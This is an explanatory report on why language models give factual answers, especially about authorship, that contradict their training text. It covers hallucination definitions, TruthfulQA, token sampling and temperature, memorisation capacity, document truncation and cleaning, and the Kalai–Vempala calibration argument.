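# Why a language model's factual answers can contradict the text it was trained on

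## What it means for an answer to contradict the training text

A language model is a program that writes text. Its developers train it on a very large collection of documents, and it can then answer questions about the people, books and events in them. Some of its answers are wrong even when the documents state the facts correctly. Authorship is convenient for studying such errors because a title page usually shows who wrote a work.

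In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues report a small test of this kind. On 9 May 2025, they asked three popular models for the title of the dissertation by Adam Kalai, the paper's first author. Each model gave a different title and a different year, and all of them were wrong.

| | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
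| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" | MIT | 2007 |
| The dissertation itself | "Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning" | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

The last row is taken from the title page of Kalai's *Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning* (2001). GPT-4o's answer has the right university and a title that includes the thesis's actual subject, on-line algorithms. The other two answers are believable but wrong throughout.

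None of the three models searched the web, so their answers came from their parameters, the large set of numbers that training produces. The training text is the whole body of documents used to set those numbers. A closed-book answer is one that draws on the parameters alone, with no search and no document supplied.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token in a stretch of text. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "DEEPSEEK", for example, may be split into D, EEP, SEE and K. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to make the tokens that came next in the text more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but doesn't consistently answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, for instance by using sample conversations and ratings of its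 answers. The documents used in post-training also count as training text, because they change the parameters too.

### Three things to compare an answer with

The answers about the dissertation are false, but the test does not show whether they contradict the training text. They could do so only if the real title appears in the text the three models were trained on, and Kalai and colleagues did not establish that it does.

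An answer can be checked against the world, the training text, or the prompt (the question and any documents supplied with it). *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with the Summer Olympics. Suppose a model's training text ends in September 2023, and a user asks it in late 2024 when the latest Summer Games took place. The answer "Tokyo, 2021" agrees with the training text but is wrong about the world, because Paris hosted the Games in summer 2024. The answer "Cape Town" contradicts both, since Cape Town has never hosted the Games. If the user instead supplies a document that says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and asks where they were held according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true of the world but contradicts the prompt.

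This report uses "divergence" only for a conflict with the training text. For a question $q$, let $A(q)$ be the set of answers asserted in the training text. A model's answer agrees with the text if it matches a member of $A(q)$, whatever the wording. It diverges if $A(q)$ is not empty and the answer is incompatible with every member. If $A(q)$ is empty, the answer is unsupported rather than divergent.

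The definition applies to each claim in an answer separately. GPT-4o's answer contained a title, a university and a year. If the training text included the dissertation's title page, the university would agree with the text, but the title and the year would contradict it. A claim can agree with the training text or contradict it whether or not the claim is true.

### Four combinations of truth and support

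Crossing the comparison with the world and the comparison with the text gives four cases.

| | Some document gives the answer | No document gives the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | "Jane Austen" for *Pride and Prejudice* | "George Santayana" for the line "Only the dead have seen the end of war", when every document credits Plato |
| **False** | "Mozart" for the tune of "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star" | "Charles Dickens" for *Pride and Prejudice* |

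The Dickens answer is a made-up example from a survey, Alansari and Luqman's *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025). It is the clearest case of the error discussed here. Any large collection of English text names Austen many times, so "Dickens" is false and also contradicts the training text.

A true answer that contradicts the whole text must be rare, such as naming Santayana when every document names Plato. True answers that no document states are more common, so lack of support in the text is a poor test of whether an answer is false. Suppose one document records that a pamphlet appeared under a pen name, another reveals whose pen name it was, and no document puts the real name next to the pamphlet's title. A model that gives the real name is stating something that no document states, although two documents together imply it. A model can also be right by luck. If one person wrote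 most of the papers in a small field, that person's name will often be the correct answer. In a related example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names Austen and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may well be true, but the reference text in their example does not contain it.

### Imitative falsehoods and TruthfulQA

*Truth Forest* (2023), a study of a method for making models more truthful, reports the Mozart answer as an output of LLaMA 2-Chat, an assistant from Meta. The tune has no recorded composer, but many people believe that Mozart wrote it, so the model probably repeated a claim from its training text.

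*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this kind of error an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has high likelihood on the training distribution. For example, plenty of text leads a model to say that a goldfish remembers things for three seconds. The paper contrasts this with a failure to learn, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123. The correct product is 152,643, and no body of text leads a model to answer 14,812.

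Their benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, all written to draw out such errors. Several are about authorship. For instance, in the answer key on Hugging Face's *truthful qa* page, the correct source of "You cannot find peace by avoiding life" is Michael Cunningham's novel *The Hours*, and "Virginia Woolf" is wrong. Cunningham gives the line to a character called Virginia Woolf, which helps explain the misattribution. The best model in 2021, a version of GPT-3 with a prompt that told it to be careful, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. The 58% overstates how much the model got right, because "I have no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of its answers were both true and informative.

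Larger models mostly did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. This would be expected if the errors came from the training text, since a larger model fits that text more closely, including its misconceptions. But the researchers chose many of the questions by discarding those that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the questions might have exploited some other weakness, such as difficulty with odd phrasing.

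Lin and colleagues tried in three ways to rule out the possibility that the wrong answers came from how the questions were chosen or worded, rather than from the training text. First, they tested GPT-Neo/J, which had not been used to filter the questions, and its larger versions also did worse. Second, they reworded the questions, which barely changed the scores. Third, they changed one to three words in each question to make an ordinary question of the same form, and the larger models did well on these. For example, GPT-3 was wrong about the origin of fortune cookies but right about the origin of chocolate chip cookies. These results are good evidence that phrasing did not cause the errors, but only indirect evidence about the training text. The researchers granted that subtler weaknesses in handling meaning were harder to exclude.

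TruthfulQA is now mostly of historical interest. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, an update from January 2025, reported that the most capable models now score highest, and that the best model tested was probably close to human level. It credited much of this to post-training. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a simple classifier with six surface features can separate many of the right answers from the wrong ones. Bang and colleagues found errors in the answer key and call the benchmark saturated, partly because its questions have entered training data. Once the training text includes the answer key, it contains both the misconception and the correction, so a model agrees with some document whichever answer it gives.

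### Hard cases

Sometimes the training text contains nothing on the point in question. Bang and colleagues construct such cases by asking about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and they treat any description of its stock as a hallucination. Under the definition above, such a description is unsupported but does not diverge from the training text. The same is true of a wrong author given for a paper that no training document mentions, though someone who sees only the answer cannot tell it from a divergence.

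A training text can contradict itself. For example, a page on Microsoft's website gives the same report number and abstract as the dissertation's title page, but lists the thesis as Kalai's *Better Computers for Better People* (2001). If the training text contained both pages, a model that gave this second title would agree with the text but be wrong according to the title page. Bang and colleagues also treat an answer as consistent with the training data if any part of the data supports it. The three titles in the test match neither version, so they would diverge from a text that contained either page or both.

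Trusting only reputable documents does not avoid such conflicts either. Microsoft's website has both the dissertation's title page and the listing that contradicts it.

*The right author appears once among many wrong mentions.* Many web pages credit Albert Einstein with the remark that insanity is doing the same thing over and over and expecting different results. MEL Magazine traces it to a 1981 Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet, while TruthfulQA's answer key states that there is no consensus on its origin. Suppose a thousand documents name Einstein and one names the pamphlet. Under the rule, both answers agree with the text. This result is uncomfortable, because one web page that mistakenly credits *Pride and Prejudice* to Dickens would likewise stop "Dickens" from counting as a divergence, however many pages name Austen.

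That seems too lenient. The remedy is to report the share of documents that support each answer, as well as whether any do. Lin and colleagues' criterion of high likelihood is already a matter of degree, so a single page supporting the answer "Dickens" would not make that error an imitative falsehood. It is better to describe an answer with so little support as "against the weight of the text" and to keep "divergence" for answers with no support.

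Counting shares also requires deciding which passages are assertions. *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein* prints the insanity remark in a chapter headed "Misattributed to Einstein". A computer search for the remark near Einstein's name would count that page as support for the misattribution, even though the page corrects it.

*The fact changed after training.* The Tokyo answer is an example, and Bang and colleagues decline to call it a hallucination. The recorded author of a book changes less often than the Olympic host, but scholars sometimes identify who wrote an anonymous book. If a model's training text ends before the discovery, the answer "anonymous" is out of date but agrees with that text. So whether an answer is correct depends on when the question is asked, and whether it contradicts the training text depends on when that text ends.

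### Hallucination, fabrication and misattribution

Researchers usually call these errors hallucinations, but they disagree about what the word means. *HalluLens*, by Bang and colleagues, defines a hallucination as an output inconsistent with the training data or the prompt, and treats falsehood as a separate problem of "factuality". Kalai and colleagues define it as a plausible falsehood, while Alansari and Luqman include both factual error and lack of support. Whether a repeated misconception such as the Mozart answer counts depends on the definition. *CHORD* (2026), a paper on detecting hallucinations, treats TruthfulQA as a direct benchmark for "factual hallucination", so the misconception counts. Under the *HalluLens* definition, it does not count if it was in the training text.

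The definitions coincide in the special case where the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues assume this for their theorem that models will make errors anyway, and they point out that no factual error can then have support in the text. Every false answer is therefore either divergent or unsupported. Real training text does contain errors, so readers need to know which definition a published hallucination rate uses.

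Alansari and Luqman reserve "factual fabrication" for claims that nobody can verify against the world, such as a named woman's journey to Mars, and use "factual contradiction" for claims that conflict with known facts. The distinction is less clear in practice. The three dissertation titles look invented, but they are also divergent if the real title was in the training text.

A misattribution is an error about who wrote or said something, whatever the cause. It may repeat a common mistake, such as crediting Einstein with the saying about insanity, contradict the training text, as in the Dickens example, or supply a name where the training text gives none. Only misattributions that contradict the training text are false divergences, so a count of all misattributions is an upper limit on the number of false divergences about authorship.

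### How anyone can know what the text contained

All of this assumes that someone can find out what $A(q)$ is. But most companies keep the training text of their commercial models secret, so researchers have had to find workarounds.

The most direct way to check whether an answer contradicts the training text is to study a model whose developers published that text. GPT-J, one of the models that Lin and colleagues tested, was trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that its compilers released. With such a model, a researcher can search the text for a title and count how often each name appears as its author. This can show that a particular answer about a real book or paper contradicts the text. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because the text may give the author in another language, under a shortened title, or in a reference list scrambled by file conversion. For an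 assistant, the researcher also needs the post-training documents. Even a complete search doesn't show which documents moved the parameters toward the answer, or whether a much larger model from a company that keeps its training text private would behave the same way.

Alternatively, researchers can write the facts themselves. They make up people and books, train a model on documents that state who wrote what, and then ask it. Since the facts exist nowhere else, the experimenters know $A(q)$ exactly, and they can change it: one mention or a hundred, a rival author in a tenth of the documents or in none. This is the best way to find out what causes an error. Its weakness is realism. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so such experiments tend to use small models or short bouts of extra training, and invented biographies are far tidier than the web. They can show that a mechanism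 exists without showing how often it accounts for errors in a commercial assistant. (The Storyhouse questions also use an invented name, but at the testing stage, where it makes sure that the text contains nothing.)

When a model's training text is secret, researchers have to use stand-ins for it. Bang and colleagues assumed that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and generated 5,000 questions from its pages. To estimate how often a page's content occurs in training text, they used harmonic centrality, a score that is higher for pages that other pages can reach through fewer links. They sorted pages into ten levels by this score and drew 500 from each. GPT-4o declined to answer about 4% of the questions, and about 45% of the answers it gave were wrong. Studies of authorship estimate frequency from citation counts instead. A much-cited paper appears in many reference lists, so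 its authors' names probably occur often in the training text.

Stand-ins for the training text can reveal a pattern across thousands of questions, such as more errors on obscure pages, but they are much less reliable for any single answer. Even if Wikipedia was in the training text, an answer marked wrong for contradicting it may agree with another site that was also included. Centrality is also measured for a whole page, and a famous page can contain a detail that appears nowhere else.

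The dissertation's title page is on a public website, and so is the page with the rival title. At least one of these pages, or a reference list that cites the dissertation, was quite likely in the training text of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 or Llama 4 Scout. The three answers are certainly false and probably contradict the training text, but only the companies that trained the models could confirm the contradiction.

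## How an answer is generated instead of looked up

A library catalogue stores a record for each work. A search for Kalai's dissertation returns either its record or nothing. The record may be wrong if a librarian mistyped it, but the catalogue cannot return a title that nobody entered. Kalai and colleagues note that a question-answering program could work this way, with a database of fixed questions and answers, a calculator for sums, and "I don't know" for everything else. Such a program would not hallucinate, but it could answer only sums and the questions in its database.

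A language model uses the text it receives to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a fixed list that often has 100,000 entries or more. It has no records to search. The probabilities add up to 1 and none is exactly zero, so there is always a next token, and the model cannot return an empty result. Even "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens, which the model generates only if it selects them over the names it could give instead.

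### One question, step by step

Suppose a user asks who wrote a certain paper.

1. A program called a tokenizer splits the question into tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. A common surname may be a single token, while a rare one may take three or four.
2. The model combines these numbers with its parameters and produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities.
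3. The software chooses one token. It can take the most probable one, or it can sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities.
4. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This continues until the chosen token is a special marker that ends the answer.

The parameters stay the same throughout, and no step compares the answer with a document. For a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

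$$P(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid q)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(t_i \mid q, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Kalai and colleagues argue that this word-by-word procedure is not to blame for wrong answers, since people also produce one word at a time, and any set of probabilities for whole answers can be rewritten as probabilities for successive words. Accuracy depends on whether the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones.

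### An example with invented numbers

In this example, which uses invented probabilities, a paper is by Baker, Novak and Hill, in that order. For simplicity, each surname is one token and only four names are possible in first place: Baker with probability 0.40, Martin with 0.25, Marsh with 0.20 and Fischer with 0.15.

Baker is the most probable name, but a sampled answer will begin with a different name 60% of the time. Real models also vary between attempts in this way. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in the autumn, and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

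A model gets a list of three authors right only if it picks the right name at every step. Suppose Baker has probability 0.40 as the first name, Novak has 0.70 once Baker is in place, and Hill has 0.80 after the other two. The chance of a wholly correct list is then 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.224, even though the right name is the most probable one at every step. Longer lists are more likely to contain an error. With a probability of 0.90 at each step, a list of ten authors is wholly correct only about 35% of the time.

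These figures for Novak and Hill assume that the earlier names were right. If the first draw produces Martin instead, and Martin usually publishes with Chen, the probability of Chen in second place might be 0.60, and Novak's might fall from 0.70 to 0.10. The model processes "Martin" as it would if the user had typed the name, so one unlucky draw can lead to a coherent list of names from the wrong research group. Researchers call this snowballing. Kalai and colleagues mention it, along with randomness in the choice of tokens, among the causes of hallucination proposed in earlier work. An assistant can still correct itself in a later sentence, but only if a correction is a probable continuation of what it has written so far.

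Tokens the model has already generated can also help it answer correctly. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and arrived at 1. This works because the count can be worked out from the spelling. Intermediate steps help less with the question of who wrote a paper, because the answer can't be worked out from the title.

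### Temperature

Most systems let their developers adjust how random the sampling is, through a number called the temperature, $T$. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, the software samples from these adjusted probabilities instead:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely token even more likely, and higher values make the probabilities more even. The results for the invented example are as follows.

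| First author | $T=0.5$ | $T=1$ | $T=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker (right) | 56% | 40% | 32% |
| Martin | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| Marsh | 14% | 20% | 23% |
| Fischer | 8% | 15% | 20% |

At a temperature of zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, so the answer would always begin with Baker. But a low temperature helps only when the correct name is the most probable one. If Baker and Martin swapped probabilities, a temperature of 0.5 would reduce Baker's probability from 25% to 22%, and a temperature of zero would produce the wrong name, Martin, every time.

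At temperature zero, a model can give the wrong surname even when the right one is the most probable, because the software chooses one token at a time. Suppose the right name, Baker, has a probability of 0.40, Martin has 0.25 and Marsh has 0.20. If Martin and Marsh both start with the token "Mar", that token has a probability of 0.45, so the software chooses it over the first token of Baker. The most probable continuation is then "tin", and the answer is Martin.

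### What pretraining rewards

The probabilities come mostly from pretraining, which adjusts the parameters to reduce a quantity called the loss. For a text of $N$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds about 4.6. (These figures use natural logarithms.)

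A coin shows what this rewards. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, considers a coin that lands heads 17 times in 20 throws. The probability of heads that makes this result most likely is 17/20, the observed frequency. The same calculation applies to an author's name. Suppose that 20 documents contain the same sentence about a paper, and that 17 of them end it with "Baker" and three, by mistake, with "Martin". If the model gives Baker the probability $p$ and Martin $1-p$, the average loss on the name is

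$$-0.85\log p-0.15\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest at $p=0.85$, where it equals 0.42. At $p=0.99$ it rises to 0.70, so the loss penalises a model for giving the right author a higher probability than the share of documents that name them. If 17 documents named Martin and three named Baker, the best value of $p$ would be 0.15. The formula doesn't depend on who wrote the paper, so the loss rewards true statements only to the extent that the text contains them more often than false ones.

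Real documents are rarely so uniform. Journals might name Baker while a web forum names Martin, and a model can learn to predict different names in the two settings. Its answer then depends partly on which kind of text the question resembles.

Kalai and colleagues give a reason why this training process tends to leave a base model calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If its higher probabilities were all too high or all too low, multiplying them by a constant would lower the loss. Once training has reached a minimum, no such improvement remains.

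The loss also gives an author's name very little weight. In a paper of 10,000 tokens, raising the probability of one surname from 0.01 to 0.90 reduces the average loss by only 0.00045. A slight improvement in predicting common words would reduce the average loss by as much.

### How much the parameters can hold

A model has to fit what it learns from the text into a limited number of parameters. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much those parameters can hold by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn evenly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits of information per token, or 704 bits in total. Because the strings had no pattern, a model could predict one better than chance only by storing something about it. The researchers calculated how many fewer bits they would need to write down the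 strings with the model's help. As they added strings, this saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used text that looks more like facts. They made up biographies with six details each, such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and trained models on sentences stating those details. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for models that had to memorise random labels.

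The estimates depend on the experiment. The table applies them to Morris and colleagues' example of a modern model, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Source of estimate | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Training tokens per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 3.6 | 3.6 gigabytes | 520 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 presentations | 2 | 2 gigabytes | 940 |
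| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 presentations | 1 | 1 gigabyte | 1,900 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | 0.8 | 0.8 gigabytes | 2,300 |

On any of these figures, the model cannot retain most of the wording. The calculation is rough, though. The largest model that Morris and colleagues trained on random strings had about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to 8 billion parameters assumes it holds for a model 400 times larger.

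A comparison in bytes gives a similar result. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) lists about 4.7 terabytes of training text for a family of models, the largest with 65 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that model could hold about 29 gigabytes, or 0.6% of the text's size. Ordinary text is repetitive and compresses well, but even at a tenth of its original size, it would be about 16 times as large as what the model could hold.

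However, lack of space alone does not explain why a model gives the wrong author. Picking one person out of a million takes about 20 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model could store about 800 million such choices if it stored nothing else, not counting the space needed for the titles. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

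What a model stores depends on how often a fact occurs and what text surrounds it. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their training biographies with seven times as much useless text. When each fact was presented 100 times, the models stored 20 times less of the useful information than they did without the useless text. Even with 1,000 presentations, they stored 1.3 times less than models trained on 100 presentations without it. Putting a special token in front of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one. The researchers compare this to starting each paragraph of Wikipedia with the site's name. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a recent model whose developers do something similar, starting each document with a line that gives its content type, language, subject area and source.

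Model size still matters for obscure facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably give both the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and one real detail about them, such as a paper or a co-author. These scores measure only the facts that models give in their answers, and models can store more than that.

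### Documents cut into pieces

Some facts are already split up when they reach the model. Developers commonly join their training documents end to end and cut the result into sequences of equal length, such as 2,048 tokens. The model processes each sequence separately, so it can't use the text in one to predict a token in another. *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an announcement that the ICML 2024 conference will take place in Vienna. If the cut falls between the name of the conference and the venue, the model cannot learn from this document where the conference is.

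Splitting a research paper into training sequences can also separate its claims from its authors' names. A paper of 12,000 tokens fills about six sequences of 2,048 tokens, and usually only the first contains the title and author line. The rest contain the paper's claims without the authors' names, unless a header repeats the names on each page.

Ding and colleagues arranged training documents so that only those longer than a whole sequence were cut. They then trained models with 13 billion parameters with and without this method. On TriviaQA, a closed-book quiz, the method raised accuracy from 57.0% to 57.2% with sequences of 2,048 tokens and from 55.2% to 56.7% with sequences of 8,192. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy rose from 43.9% to 46.7% with the shorter sequences, but an easier set showed no improvement. They suggest that cutting a document does more harm to rare facts,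 because common facts also appear in other documents. This is plausible for little-cited papers, but the evidence is limited, and the method would not help with the 12,000-token paper, which is longer than either sequence length and would still be cut.

Other evidence suggests that a name and the thing it belongs to need to appear close together. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models on pieces of English Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and things each piece mentioned. The best predictor of a correct answer was the number of pieces that mentioned both the question's subject and its answer, which worked better than counting mentions of either one alone or the number of people who viewed the subject's page. For very common facts, correct answers were also associated with pieces that used full names instead of "he" or "the team". These are correlations,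 and the researchers suggest replacing pronouns with names in the training text to test whether the wording is the cause.

### Names removed before training

Developers also delete parts of documents before training, often including the author's name. For LLaMA, Touvron and colleagues removed the bibliography and everything before the first section from scientific papers on arXiv, which normally deletes the title and author names. *Tele-LLMs* (2024), on models for telecommunications, describes a procedure that removes the opening part of each paper's source file but keeps the title. The opening part often includes the author names, so a title may remain without them.

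Cleaning web pages can also remove their authors' names. *Dripper* (2025) presents a small language model that separates the main content of a web page from menus, advertisements and other clutter. The instructions for labelling its training examples treat author names, publication times and usernames as clutter, except for details that define what the page is about, such as the author of a book. A blog post would therefore lose its writer's name, but a bookseller's page for a Jane Austen novel would keep hers. The process behind *AICC* (2025), a collection of 7.3 trillion tokens of web text, removes page headers and sidebars, where many sites print the author's name.

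This cleaning has benefits. A model trained on text from Dripper averaged 50.8% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 49.7% for one trained on text from an older tool. But none of the benchmarks tests knowledge of who wrote what, so the comparison would show little of any harm caused by missing names.

Whether a wrong answer about a text's author counts as divergent can depend on whether the text was cut or cleaned. Cutting leaves the author's name in the training text, so a wrong answer can contradict it. Cleaning may remove the name from every copy, in which case a wrong answer is unsupported rather than divergent, even though the original page still has the right name.

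### Ted Chiang's blurry copy of the web

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared this loss of detail to image compression in "ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web", an essay published in *The New Yorker* in February 2023. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding fine detail. Chiang begins with a German construction company's photocopier, which copied a floor plan of three rooms measuring 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres but labelled all three as 14.13. To save memory, the machine had stored a single image for labels it classed as similar. The copy was legible, so nobody could spot the error without the original. Chiang argues that a language model is a similarly compressed version of the web, and that its hallucinations are the same kind of error.

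The comparison to compression has a mathematical basis. A standard compression method needs about $-\log_2 p$ bits to store a token that the model gives probability $p$, so a model with a lower pretraining loss is also a better compressor. Morris and colleagues used this relationship to measure storage. Li calls today's leading models "compressed images of the expert discourse of their era" and describes an error that fits Chiang's account well. In May 2024, GPT-4o could confirm that a Chinese university's annual hacking contest existed, but it invented the names of the challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a later model from Anthropic, listed 19 real challenge names.

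One objection to the JPEG comparison is that models lose detail very unevenly. A JPEG loses fine detail across the whole picture, whereas strong models retain most prominent facts and can reproduce some passages word for word. Whether a model retains an author's name depends on how often the name appears with the title and on what the developers cut or deleted, and the comparison doesn't account for either.

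A more serious objection to comparing a model to a blurred copy of its training text is that models also learn general rules. Morris and colleagues found that once the text exceeds a model's capacity, the model keeps less about individual passages and more about the patterns they share. A model can add two numbers whose sum it has never encountered, which it could not do from a blurred copy of a page of sums. Chiang anticipated this objection, writing that the best way to compress a large collection of sums is to learn arithmetic, and took GPT-3's errors with large numbers as a sign that it had not done so. That evidence is now out of date, and Li describes tests of reasoning as largely saturated. Li's results suggest the comparison still holds for arbitrary facts such as founding years, which a model has to store because it cannot work them out.

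The comparison also leaves out how a model produces an answer. A JPEG shows the same picture every time, but a model can name Baker on one attempt and Martin on the next. Post-training can also make a model more likely to say "I don't know" where the stored detail is poor, while a photocopier prints 14.13 with no sign that anything is missing.

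## The argument that error-free text still yields false answers

Language models would give false answers even if their training text contained no mistakes and cleaning had removed no facts. Kalai and Vempala proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that a base model trained on error-free text will still generate falsehoods, at a rate that can be estimated from the text. Kalai and colleagues extended the proof to models that answer questions and may reply "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, presents a version of the argument.

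### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the training text contains only true statements. This makes the result stronger, because flawed text would probably lead to more errors.

It also assumes that the facts are arbitrary, so a model can't work out missing ones from the text. Kalai and Vempala's example is a post saying that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. No rule predicts what she ate. By contrast, a model that has learned how numbers work can tell that 572 is less than 120,523 without having read it. In the 2025 version, each question has one right answer, drawn at random from a list of options, and the answer to one question gives no information about any other, which is nearly the case with birthdays.

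Finally, the model has to be calibrated, as base models tend to be. The 2025 proof needs only a weak form of calibration, which concerns a single probability threshold.

### The "Is it valid?" problem

Kalai and colleagues show that generating only true statements is at least as hard as telling true statements from false ones. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from the same source as the training text, so they belong to $V$, the set of plausible true statements. The other half are drawn uniformly at random from $E$, the set of plausible false statements.

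A language model can take this test without further training. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. Let $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ be the share of test items it gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ the share of its own generated statements that are false. Then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

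The fraction $|V|/|E|$ is small when falsehoods far outnumber truths, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The proof deals separately with the two mistakes the model can make in the test.

1. The model may accept a false statement. It must then give that statement a probability above $1/|E|$, although the statement makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. The model therefore generates such falsehoods at least twice as often as they cause mistakes in the test.
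2. The model may reject true statements. If the rejected ones make up 20% of the training text, they make up 10% of the test. A calibrated model must also draw about 20% of its output from statements below the threshold. Little of that output can be true, because there are only $|V|$ true statements and the model gives each rejected one a probability of at most $1/|E|$. So almost 20% of its output is false, which is again about twice the share of mistakes in the test.

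For a model that answers questions, the fraction becomes the largest number of acceptable answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half of the test wrong. With $\delta = 0$, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's true error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

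The bound can also be useless when the model is poorly calibrated. If the model puts all its probability on one wrong date, it is always wrong, but $\delta$ is 1 and the bound falls to zero.

### Why pretraining pushes towards calibration

Let $A$ be the set of statements the model accepts. Then $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output that falls in $A$, written $\hat p(A)$, and the share of the training distribution that does, written $p(A)$. If 90% of the output and 80% of the training distribution fall in $A$, $\delta$ is 0.1.

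The earlier point that rescaling lowers the loss of a miscalibrated model can now be made exact. Multiplying the probability of every statement in $A$ by a number $s$, and then adjusting all the probabilities so that they add up to 1 again, changes the loss by

$$-p(A)\ln s+\ln\bigl(1+(s-1)\,\hat p(A)\bigr)$$

At $s=1$, where the model is unchanged, the slope of this expression is $\hat p(A)-p(A)$. The size of this slope is $\delta$, so rescaling can reduce the loss unless $\delta$ is zero. In the example, the best choice is $s=0.44$, which lowers the model's share to 80% and reduces the loss by 0.044 per statement. The argument works only if the parameters can produce this kind of rescaling.

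A small $\delta$ does not make a model good, since a model that gives every plausible statement the same probability also has $\delta=0$. Calibration is also hard to check directly because it concerns statements, not tokens. As *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains, different wordings of a claim count as one statement, so the statement's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. The usual evidence for calibration is OpenAI's finding that the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Kalai and Vempala point out that this is a different kind of calibration from the one in their proof.

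### Estimating what the text leaves out

The remaining step is to find how often a model will face a question that the text doesn't answer. Alan Turing found a way to measure what is missing from a text by using the text itself, and the statistician I. J. Good published the method in 1953.

A fact removed at random from a sample of $N$ facts will be absent from the rest only if it occurred exactly once. The chance of this is the number of such facts, called singletons, divided by $N$. The removed fact is roughly as likely to be absent from the rest as the next fact drawn from the same source is to be new. The share of singletons therefore estimates the chance that the next fact will be new, which statisticians call the missing mass. With 100 million examples, the estimate has a 99% probability of being within 0.06 percentage points of the true value.

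The singleton rate is a share of all examples, not of distinct facts. If six of ten examples give Einstein's birthday, two give another person's, and the other two each give a different person's, the singleton rate is 2/10, although half of the four birthdays appear only once.

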